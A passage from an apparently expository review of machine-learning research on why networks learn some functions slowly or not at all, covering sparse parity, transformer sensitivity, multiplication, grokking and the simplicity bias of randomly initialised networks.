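They propose replacing ETH with an older, weaker hypothesis that rules out only algorithms running in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, and the new algorithms are slower than that. The speed-up is also only theoretical so far. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that if the number of conditions per variable is bounded, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment for any list of conditions short enough to write down.

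The refutation does not disprove the conjecture about noisy parity. Cryptographers assume directly that noisy parity is hard, and whether this follows from the hardness of worst-case problems is a central open question, according to Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. An algorithm from 2003 already solves noisy parity over subsets of any size in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, slightly faster than exponential, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). A slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore doesn't contradict anything that researchers believed about parity. It is still a reason for caution about unproved claims, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations show the importance of unconditional bounds.

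Evidence from related problems doesn't settle the matter. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, cites evidence that the problem takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ time when every equation involves only $k$ bits but the hidden pattern may involve all of them. In sparse parity, the hidden pattern is small, which makes recovery easier, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026). Bangachev also warns that limits for restricted classes of algorithms can badly mispredict how hard such problems are, because even simple methods based on Gaussian elimination fall outside those classes.

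*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions that depend on a few hidden bits. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, and does not use the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The class allows any function of the hidden bits, and the inputs may follow any distribution, so the result is consistent with noiseless parity being easy to learn.

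### Small parities and hidden progress

Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary training does find small parities. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bits with $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions, a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 examples at each step, several loss functions, and 15 network designs, including ordinary ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of four step sizes, though networks with the minimum of $k$ hidden units and a transformer trained with Adam were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

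The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the minimum the statistical-query bound allows. The exponent increased on larger problems. Even with a batch size of 1, a run of 100,000 steps uses 100,000 examples, while Gaussian elimination needs about 40 examples.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the drop was not the result of random guessing that eventually succeeded. Random guessing is most likely to succeed on the first try, yet none of a million training runs finished unusually early. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different examples. The largest change in any weight from its starting value also grew during the plateau, while the error hardly changed.

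The small gradient signal explains this progress. For one ReLU unit with all its weights at 1, trained on parities with 4 hidden positions among 31, the average gradient is about 0.0025 in size on a hidden position and 0.0003 on any other. A single example's gradient varies by about 0.7, so averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes some 80,000 examples. Each step still pushes the weights on the hidden positions slightly in a consistent direction on average, and these pushes add up.

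The sudden drop follows from the way the hidden weights depend on one another. Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each containing one hidden position. A hidden weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$ hidden weights. For $k=3$ and equal weights, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2,\qquad w(t)=\frac{w_0}{1-w_0t}$$

A weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.02 after 50 units of time, 0.1 after 90 and 1 after 99. Most of the training time passes before the hidden weights are large enough to affect the error.

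Barak and colleagues prove that a fixed set of features, including those of the neural tangent kernel, cannot fit every sparse parity unless the number of features or the size of the weights is very large. Their small networks succeeded because training changed the features, so the fixed-kernel explanation for the order in which networks learn sine waves does not apply to them.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

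Transformers have trouble learning parity even when it covers all $n$ bits. There is then only one possible subset, so no positions are hidden and the statistical-query bound doesn't explain the difficulty. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain it with average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs.

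| Function of $n$ bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 |
| Parity of $k$ positions | $k$ |
| Whether ones are in the majority | about $\sqrt n$ |
| Parity of all positions | $n$ |

Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, much as other networks tend to learn slowly varying waves. Hahn and Rofin trace this tendency to the architecture. Attention averages over many positions, so a single bit has less influence on the output as the input gets longer. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, can magnify a tiny difference. Chiang and Cholak used this to build a transformer that computes parity, although they couldn't find such a solution by training. The magnification also makes the output very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

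Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in output after a tiny random change to the weights. For a wide enough transformer with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, they prove that on long inputs

$$\text{sharpness}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For full parity the right-hand side is 1, which is also the squared change from replacing every answer with 0. Weights that compute parity exist, but nearly all the weights around them compute something else, so training is unlikely to reach them or stay there. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a related finding by Vasudeva and colleagues that lower sensitivity goes with flatter minima and better robustness.

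For three hidden positions among 1,000, the bound is only 0.003, so it does not imply that sparse parity is hard to learn, and transformers can learn it well. The obstacle to full parity also depends on the architecture and on how the model produces its answer. Recurrent networks learn full parity easily because they read one bit at a time and can keep a running count. Hahn and Rofin find that the forced sharpness disappears when a transformer can write out intermediate steps.

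### When more data slows training

Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, on parities of a hidden subset containing half of the $d$ input bits. Using half the bits keeps the number of possible subsets high, at 12,870 for 16 bits and 705,432 for 22. All runs used batches of 256. In the first set of experiments, each network trained for at most 10,000 steps.

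With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the MLP learned parities of up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. When every example was new, the transformer failed on parities of more than 10 bits. Paren then scaled the number of steps with the amount of data, so that the network saw each example about 320 times. The transformer's accuracies on 18 bits were as follows.

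| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: new data | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not run | not run | 100% | 100% |

In 10,000 steps, the network memorised a training set of 2,400 examples but could not fit one of 80,000. With 100,000 steps on the larger set, it solved the problem completely, so the earlier failure was due to optimisation error, not a limit of the architecture. At 8,000 examples the two step budgets are the same, so the 5-point difference between their results on new data gives an idea of how much repeated runs vary.

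Paren argues that varied data slow the transformer even when each example is seen the same number of times. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, even though the larger set was trained for ten times as many steps. Accuracy on new data was 59.7% for the smaller set and 70.2% for the larger, so much of the smaller set's higher training accuracy must have been memorisation. This makes the comparison less convincing than the one with fixed steps.

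Repeating a small dataset may help because chance correlations in it give the network a stronger signal to start from. Paren suggests that more varied data make the gradient noisier relative to its signal, but does not measure this. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of steps and then on all of it worked better than switching earlier.

When some labels were wrong, the transformer was better than the MLP at learning the parity instead of memorising the wrong labels, but the MLP was better at learning long parities when few labels were wrong. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights, a different step size and more regularisation, so we can't attribute these differences to architecture alone.

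Paren also tested a simple, imperfect feature against a harder, perfect one, as Shah and colleagues had done with slabs. With an 8-bit parity that was right 85% of the time and another of 6 to 12 bits that could be perfect, the MLP and the transformer both used the better feature in all cases once they had at least 80,000 examples. Another test combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with one perfect parity of 10 or more bits. A majority vote of the five short ones is only 68% accurate, yet networks trained on 8,000 examples mostly failed to learn the perfect parity while fitting about 99.9% of the training data. When every example was new, the MLP improved but the transformer often got worse. More data can therefore overcome a preference for simple features, but only if training can still find the complex one.

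### A network built to run any learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon also prove a positive result that seems to contradict their negative one. For any problem that some algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, they construct a polynomial-size network, with particular starting weights, that reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by SGD on one example at a time. The construction doesn't depend on which function is being learned, so for parity the same starting weights work whichever subset is hidden.

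The network works like a computer, with fixed circuits that carry out the steps of the learning algorithm and other weights that serve as memory. The circuits are designed so that training doesn't alter them. They set the outputs and derivatives so that the next SGD update changes exactly the weights that need changing. SGD changes nothing when the network has already predicted a label correctly, which could bias the stored sample. The general construction avoids this bias with extra random bits. Parity doesn't need them, because an algorithm can solve it using only the examples with one of the two labels.

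This is possible because the gradient for a single example can reveal that example's exact input and label. A network can store about $n$ examples in this way and then carry out Gaussian elimination. In a large batch, the gradients of different examples blend together and the individual equations are lost. Abbe and Sandon's lower bound on the error shows the same dependence on the batch size $m$:

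$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\Big)^{1/4}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, CP is the cross-predictability, and $J$ is the sum of the sizes of the updates the network would make if the labels were random. The error stays near one half when the batch is huge and CP is tiny, but at a batch size of $m=1$ the bound no longer rules out success.

| Network and starting weights | Gradients | Parity over a random subset |
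|---|---|---|
| Any of polynomial size | Very large batches, with slight noise | Proved to fail |
| Specially built | One example at a time | Proved to succeed |
| Ordinary, random | One example at a time | Conjectured to fail |

The positive result means that neither the SGD update rule alone nor a lack of expressive power makes parity hard. With one example per step, the architecture and starting weights can determine whether accuracy is at chance or near perfect. But the specially built network succeeds because its starting weights already implement Gaussian elimination, and SGD only writes to the network's memory. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether an ordinary network can find parity by gradually reducing its error.

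For ordinary networks with random weights and one example per step, the limit remains a conjecture. Abbe and Sandon expect training not to succeed within a polynomial number of steps when the target is almost uncorrelated with the outputs of randomly initialised networks. Barak and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since they report no fast method like elimination even with a batch size of 1. Paren also cites a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer have trouble learning a fixed parity as $k$ grows, even though there is no unknown subset to search for.

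Changing the data can remove the obstacle without a special network. Suppose $k=3$ and only 10% of the bits are ones, so the average bit is 0.8 in the $\pm1$ notation. The average of $y\,x_i$ is then $0.8^2=0.64$ for a hidden position and $0.8^4=0.41$ for any other. A few hundred examples are enough to see the difference. Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that gradient training can learn parities efficiently on suitable non-uniform inputs, so the difficulty for ordinary networks also depends on the bits being uniformly random.

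## Multiplication and modular addition: staying in or leaving the first solution found

In ordinary arithmetic, unlike parity, a partial solution can get much of the answer right, and a network may learn one long before the full rule, or instead of it. Researchers have examined the insides of small transformers trained on multiplication and on modular addition, and compared the first solution training reached with a better one in the same model class. Training stayed in the first solution on multiplication but left it on modular addition, sometimes only after hundreds of thousands of steps.

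### Which digits depend on which

Write two four-digit numbers as $a_3a_2a_1a_0$ and $b_3b_2b_1b_0$, with the units digits last. Long multiplication adds up products of digits column by column and carries the excess:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k\bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

Here $c_k$ is the answer's digit in column $k$, $r_k$ is the carry into the next column, and $\hat c_k$ is the running sum. For 4827 × 3196, the columns are as follows.

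| Column | Products of digits | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 2×6 + 7×9 | 75 | 4 | 79 | 9 |
| 2 | 8×6 + 2×9 + 7×1 | 73 | 7 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 4×6 + 8×9 + 2×1 + 7×3 | 119 | 8 | 127 | 7 |
| 4 | 4×9 + 8×1 + 2×3 | 50 | 12 | 62 | 2 |
| 5 | 4×1 + 8×3 | 28 | 6 | 34 | 4 |
| 6 | 4×3 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

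The product of 4827 and 3196 is 15,427,092. Counting from the right, the digit in column 0 depends on one digit product, the digit in column 1 on three once the carry is included, and the digit in column 4 on thirteen. The 7 in 4827 affects column 4 only through the carry. Changing it to 8 gives 15,430,288, and the digit in column 4 goes from 2 to 3 because the carry into that column rises from 12 to 13.

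The leading digits depend on all sixteen products, but a rough estimate is often enough to get them. Rounding to 4800 × 3200 gives 15,360,000, which has the right first three digits to within one unit. The middle digits are hard because many products affect them and an estimate doesn't help.

### One architecture, two results

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers from random weights on the same 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. Both had two layers, with four attention heads per layer, and read and wrote numbers units digit first. The ordinary network received only problems and answers. The stepwise network at first also received the working, such as 48, 360 and their total, 408, for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted another eight symbols from the start of the working, until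 only the problem and the answer remained. They took this method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024).

The stepwise network got every test product right after 13 passes. The ordinary network got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and training it for 60 passes changed nothing. An ordinary network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The ordinary network also got only about 1% of its *training* products right, so its failure is almost entirely optimisation error. By the end of its training, the stepwise network took the same input and had the same architecture, so ordinary training could have reached its weights. The gap to best in class is about 99 percentage points of whole-product accuracy. Shah's networks, by contrast, fitted nearly all their training data but fell short on new examples.

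These were small models trained for the experiment, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Their scores don't measure what today's large models can do. Bai and colleagues note that some of those can multiply long numbers, possibly by using tools.

The ordinary network learned answer digits 0, 1 and 7 first and digit 2 later, but never learned digits 3 to 6. To see why, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on the network's scores for each answer digit. In the ordinary network, early digits of the problem did not affect the middle of the answer as they should have. They also tried to read the running sum $\hat c_k$ from the internal values with a linear formula, which worked much better in the stepwise network.

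Bai and colleagues describe the ordinary network as stuck in a local optimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. The evidence for a plateau is good, but it doesn't establish a local optimum, since a very slow stretch of training would look similar. The unlearned digits still produced sizeable gradients, but this doesn't rule out a local optimum. Gradients can be large on each batch and still average out to almost nothing, as they do in parity.

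### Where the stepwise network keeps its products

The stepwise network stores intermediate results at earlier positions in its input. In the first layer, each attention head picks out only a pair of digits at a time, so the internal values at that position contain the information needed for their product. When the network writes an answer digit, the second layer reads the products needed for that digit from those earlier positions.

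Take digit 2 of 4827 × 3196. The network needs 8×6, 2×9 and 7×1, plus the carry from the columns below.

1. At the position of the 6, the first layer collects the digits for 8×6.
2. At the position of the 1, one head collects the digits for 2×9 and another collects those for 7×1.
3. At the position of the first answer digit, the heads collect the digits for 2×6 and 7×9, which determine most of the carry.
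4. When digit 2 is due, the second layer reads all three positions.

The network doesn't store a product as a written number. A head that puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on one digit and the rest on another outputs roughly

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are lists of numbers standing for the two digits. Different pairs of digits give different points, from which later parts of the network can work out the product. The final layer arranges the ten possible answer digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern in the ordinary network.

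### Repairing ordinary training

If the missing ingredient is the running sum, asking for it directly should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output $\hat c_k$ at each answer digit. They added its squared error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^{h}-\hat c_k\big)^2$$

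where $z_k^h$ is the output for head $h$. In the worked example, the targets are the eight running sums in the table: 42, 79, 80, 127, 62, 34, 15 and 1. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever receiving written working. It learned the outer digits first and then moved inwards, with digit 5 last.

Both repairs supply something that ordinary training lacked. The running sums can be computed from the problem, so they add no information about which answer is correct, but they give the network a separate error signal for each stage of the calculation. The experiment shows that a good solution exists and that extra guidance leads to it, but not that training on answers alone could never reach it.

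A transformer can learn the middle digits, at least in a different format. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplication problems, giving it only the answers. With a space between consecutive digits, its best run got 89% of products right, and two other runs got 80% and 78%. Without the spaces, it got 1% right and still hadn't learned the middle digits after 200,000 steps.

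A plausible reason is that the space before each digit gives the network a position used only to predict that digit. Satariyan and colleagues found the carry there, encoded as an angle around a ring. In one test, they copied the internal state at that position from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with the same column sum but a carry of 10. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that a carry of 5 would give. The remaining mistakes in its products were nearly always off by one, as a slightly wrong angle would produce.

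The comparison is weak in two ways. Satariyan and colleagues ran the format without spaces only once, and spaces give the network more positions at which to compute, so it can't compute exactly the same set of functions in both formats. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the failure to multiplication itself.

Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of symbols. Wei laid out the products of binary digits on a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, applied repeatedly to the grid, learned the rule from numbers of up to six bits and then made no mistakes in tests on 4,096-bit numbers.

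The grid gave this network every product of two digits, and training gave it the correct result of every step. A transformer given the same help learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei's result is therefore strong evidence that representation and architecture create the long-range dependencies, but only weak evidence about what a network can find from answers alone.

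### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, the network does move on from the first solution it finds in training. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network trains on only some of them. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 50 is next to 51.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that a small transformer can quickly memorise the training entries in such a table and learn the rule much later. They called this delayed jump "grokking". In their most extreme example, division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of the table. It fitted those entries almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become almost perfect.

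Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, about 3,830 entries. Every step used all of these, so one step is also one epoch, or pass through the data. The final network treats addition as rotation. It first turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$, then combines them with the school identity

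$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. From these it computes a score for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

If $c$ is correct, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The main network used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, with each weight $\alpha_k$ set to 1 for illustration, three of the candidates score as follows.

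| Candidate | Score from $k=14$ alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

A single frequency barely distinguishes 37 from 45, but several together can, because a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency rarely scores well on the others. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network works this way by deleting parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

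The same deletions, applied to earlier stages of training, show when the rotation method appeared.

| Epochs | Accuracy on new entries | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | low | memorises the training entries; the five frequencies play no part |
| 1,400–9,400 | still low | the rotation method grows while the sum of squared weights falls |
| 9,400–14,000 | jumps to nearly 100% | the memorised answers fade and the weights shrink sharply |

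Most of the rotation circuit therefore formed while accuracy on new entries barely changed. Accuracy jumped later, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with the circuit.

### Why the network leaves

The memorising solution already has almost no training loss, so fitting the data better can't be the main reason for leaving it. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, provides another. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues propose that the general solution is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The network therefore memorises first, and weight decay then favours moving weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

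In a simple simulation with two hand-built circuits, Varma and colleagues found that the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient, and that there was no delay when both circuits were equally fast to learn.

The same theory predicts that a network can return to memorising after learning the general rule. A memorising circuit has to store more with every training example, while a general one doesn't, so memorising should be more efficient when the dataset is small enough. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on far fewer examples. Accuracy on new entries collapsed, a reversal they call "ungrokking". Near the critical dataset size, one network's accuracy levelled off at 83%. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the balance between circuits, rather than on a general tendency for long training to lead to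 the general rule.

The multiplication network could have reduced its training loss much more by leaving its first solution than the addition network could, but it stayed. This is probably because the addition network had a gradual route to its later solution. Its rotation circuit can grow alongside the memorised answers as weight decay keeps changing the weights, while the network still fits its training data. Nobody has found a comparable route from the ordinary multiplication network's solution to the correct one.

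Training length could also explain part of the difference. Nanda's network processed about 38 million examples, counting repeats, before its accuracy jumped, while Bai's ordinary network processed about 4.8 million. But Satariyan's network without spaces processed about 26 million and still had not learned the middle digits. That makes too little training a less likely explanation, though it was a single run with a different network.

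### What sets the delay

Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is small and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a version of this for training with infinitely small steps and weak weight decay. The weights first settle in a region where the training loss has no slope. Then, after a time of order $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ here is the strength of weight decay, they drift within that region towards the smallest weights nearby.

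With ordinary gradient descent, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so their squared size $V$ shrinks as $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turn this into a forecast for AdamW, a common optimiser with weight decay:

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

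Here $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared size when the network has memorised its data, $V_\star$ is the squared size at which accuracy on new entries jumps, and $\kappa$ corrects for the optimiser. They measured $\kappa\approx0.24$ for one-layer transformers. If $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and $V$ falls tenfold, the delay is about 4,800 steps, and halving the weight decay $\lambda$ doubles it.

After setting the constants from one configuration, they predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the delays differed by a factor of up to 41. Repeated runs of the same configuration vary by about 20%, so the predictions were about as accurate as that variation allows. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same dependence on $\eta\lambda$ exactly for linear models and adds the effect of momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.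 When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, so a momentum $\beta$ of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth of what it would be without momentum.

Does the network have to wait until its weights are small? In the *First-Passage* experiments, freezing the size of the weights after memorisation, or removing weight decay at that point, stopped all six runs from generalising, while three untouched runs succeeded. That looks like a strict requirement. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found something softer. They held the norm, the square root of $V$, at chosen levels throughout training, and the networks eventually learned the rule at each level they tested. If $\rho$ is the held norm divided by its usual value at the jump, then for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.15

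$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

A norm 10% above the usual value therefore roughly doubles the number of training steps before the network generalises. A network that seems unable to generalise may just need more steps than the experiment allows.

These formulas don't cover every case of grokking. Power's million-step run used no weight decay, while Nanda's networks failed to learn the rule without some form of regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer one reason for such failures in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. After memorising, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores without changing any answers. The scores then become so large that rounding errors stop further learning. When Prieto and colleagues prevented this, networks grokked without weight decay.

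The results also depend on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of 15 runs on sparse parity showed a delay, and the weights grew instead of shrinking. Grokking did occur on sparse parity in the later experiments with a held norm, but holding the norm above its usual value didn't have the same effect there.

### Found early is not the same as simple

In modular addition, training memorized the 3,830 training answers before it found the general rule, even though the memorized list is more complex by the usual measures. Each answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so the list takes about 26,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" takes far fewer.

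The networks themselves show the same pattern. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues compressed networks at different points in training, after discarding detail in the weights that hardly affected the loss. The compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks learned the rule. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses a different measure, related to counting a network's linear pieces, and also finds that it falls between memorisation and generalisation.

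The memorised list counts as simpler only if "simple" means quick to learn, and that definition can't explain why training found the list first.

Frequency doesn't explain the order either. The five frequencies in Nanda's network were not the five lowest, and networks with other random seeds used different ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, the frequency that comes to dominate each unit is the one with the largest starting size and the best-aligned starting phase. The preference for slow waves in the earlier experiments depended on nearby inputs being similar. Here the inputs are unrelated symbols, so slow waves have no such advantage.

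Multiplication is harder to judge, because Bai and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of their networks. The ordinary network's first digits are simple in one respect, since digits 0 and 1 need only a few products. But its solution is probably not the shortest description of the whole dataset. It gets at least one digit wrong in nearly all of the 80,800 products, and correcting them at even one bit each would take about 80,000 bits. Wei's 321 weights take about 10,000 bits at full precision. This comparison is rough, because the grid does part of the computation and a transformer may need many more bits to carry out the same rule.

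The amount of data can also change which solution training finds first. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the addition table instead of 30%, the long delay disappeared, and the losses on training and new entries fell together. The rule for modular addition was the same length as before, but training now reached it without first settling on a memorised list.

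## Where the bias comes from: architecture, loss, update rule or data

Most evidence for simplicity bias comes from trained networks, where the architecture, loss, update rule, starting weights and data all affect the result. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed can show where a bias comes from. In modular addition, for example, a larger training set removed the memorising phase, although the network and the update rule stayed the same. If networks with random weights already compute simple functions, the bias can't come from SGD alone.

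### Networks that nobody has trained

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for small networks and computed each network's output over a grid of inputs. With two inputs, the result is a greyscale picture. They scored each picture by its average frequency, the degree of the polynomials that describe it and how well it compresses. The three scores largely agreed.

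Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. The difference comes from how each unit responds to larger weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and added constant by 100 makes its output 100 times larger but leaves the shape unchanged. A tanh unit levels off at −1 and +1, so the same scaling turns the gentle slope of tanh(*x*) into tanh(100*x*), which is almost a jump. Several layers of these jumps produce a very irregular function.

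Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity, while multiplying internal values together raised it. Width had no effect. Untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, followed the same pattern, producing more repetitive output with ReLU units than with tanh or sine units.

Teney and colleagues built a network that adds up sine waves and has no built-in preference for any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. So gradient descent does not give every architecture a useful preference for simple functions.

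Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether random networks' preference for simple functions affects trained networks. Their networks had ten layers of tanh units and learned yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference. After training on 64 of the inputs, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse on the other 64 when the target function was simple. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

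The weakened preference for simple functions was still strong, but complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with a description of $K$ bits grows as $2^K$. If a random network computes each of them with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the 120-bit functions are together about 1,000 times as likely as the 20-bit ones. SGD did not correct for this. But the larger weights also gave SGD a different starting point, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the preference among functions.

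### Guessing weights until the network fits

A more direct test removes the gradient. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights and kept the networks that fit the training data. They reported that these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, so almost any method that finds a fit will find one that generalises. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with their sine-wave network, which suggests the bias comes from the architecture rather than the loss.

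In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with random sampling function by function. They trained a ReLU network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, stopping each run as soon as the network got all 10,000 training images right, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. About $10^{30}$ sets of answers are possible, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the runs, and random sampling produced the same few. The 913 sets of answers that both methods produced accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The average error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with sampling.

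Guessing weights at random until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard's team instead sampled from a Gaussian process, which approximates a random network and matches it exactly only at infinite width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did guess the weights of actual networks, but this limited them to two classes and at most 32 training images.

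They also found a problem with the starting weights in the earlier comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for such networks. With these weights and 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the result for guessing hardly changed. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of them.

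In these ReLU networks, rescaling a layer's weights never changes the predicted label. So the scale could not affect the guessed networks' accuracy, and the 13-point improvement must have come from training. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and training improved the networks' accuracy in almost every case.

Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and the same or worse with SGD, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. Random weights fit the training data less often in deeper networks, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. That interpretation conflicts with *Neural Redshift*, where depth barely changed the complexity of ReLU networks. A low chance of fitting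 is also weak evidence of complexity, because a random network that gives nearly every image the same label would seldom fit either.

### More data, smaller advantage

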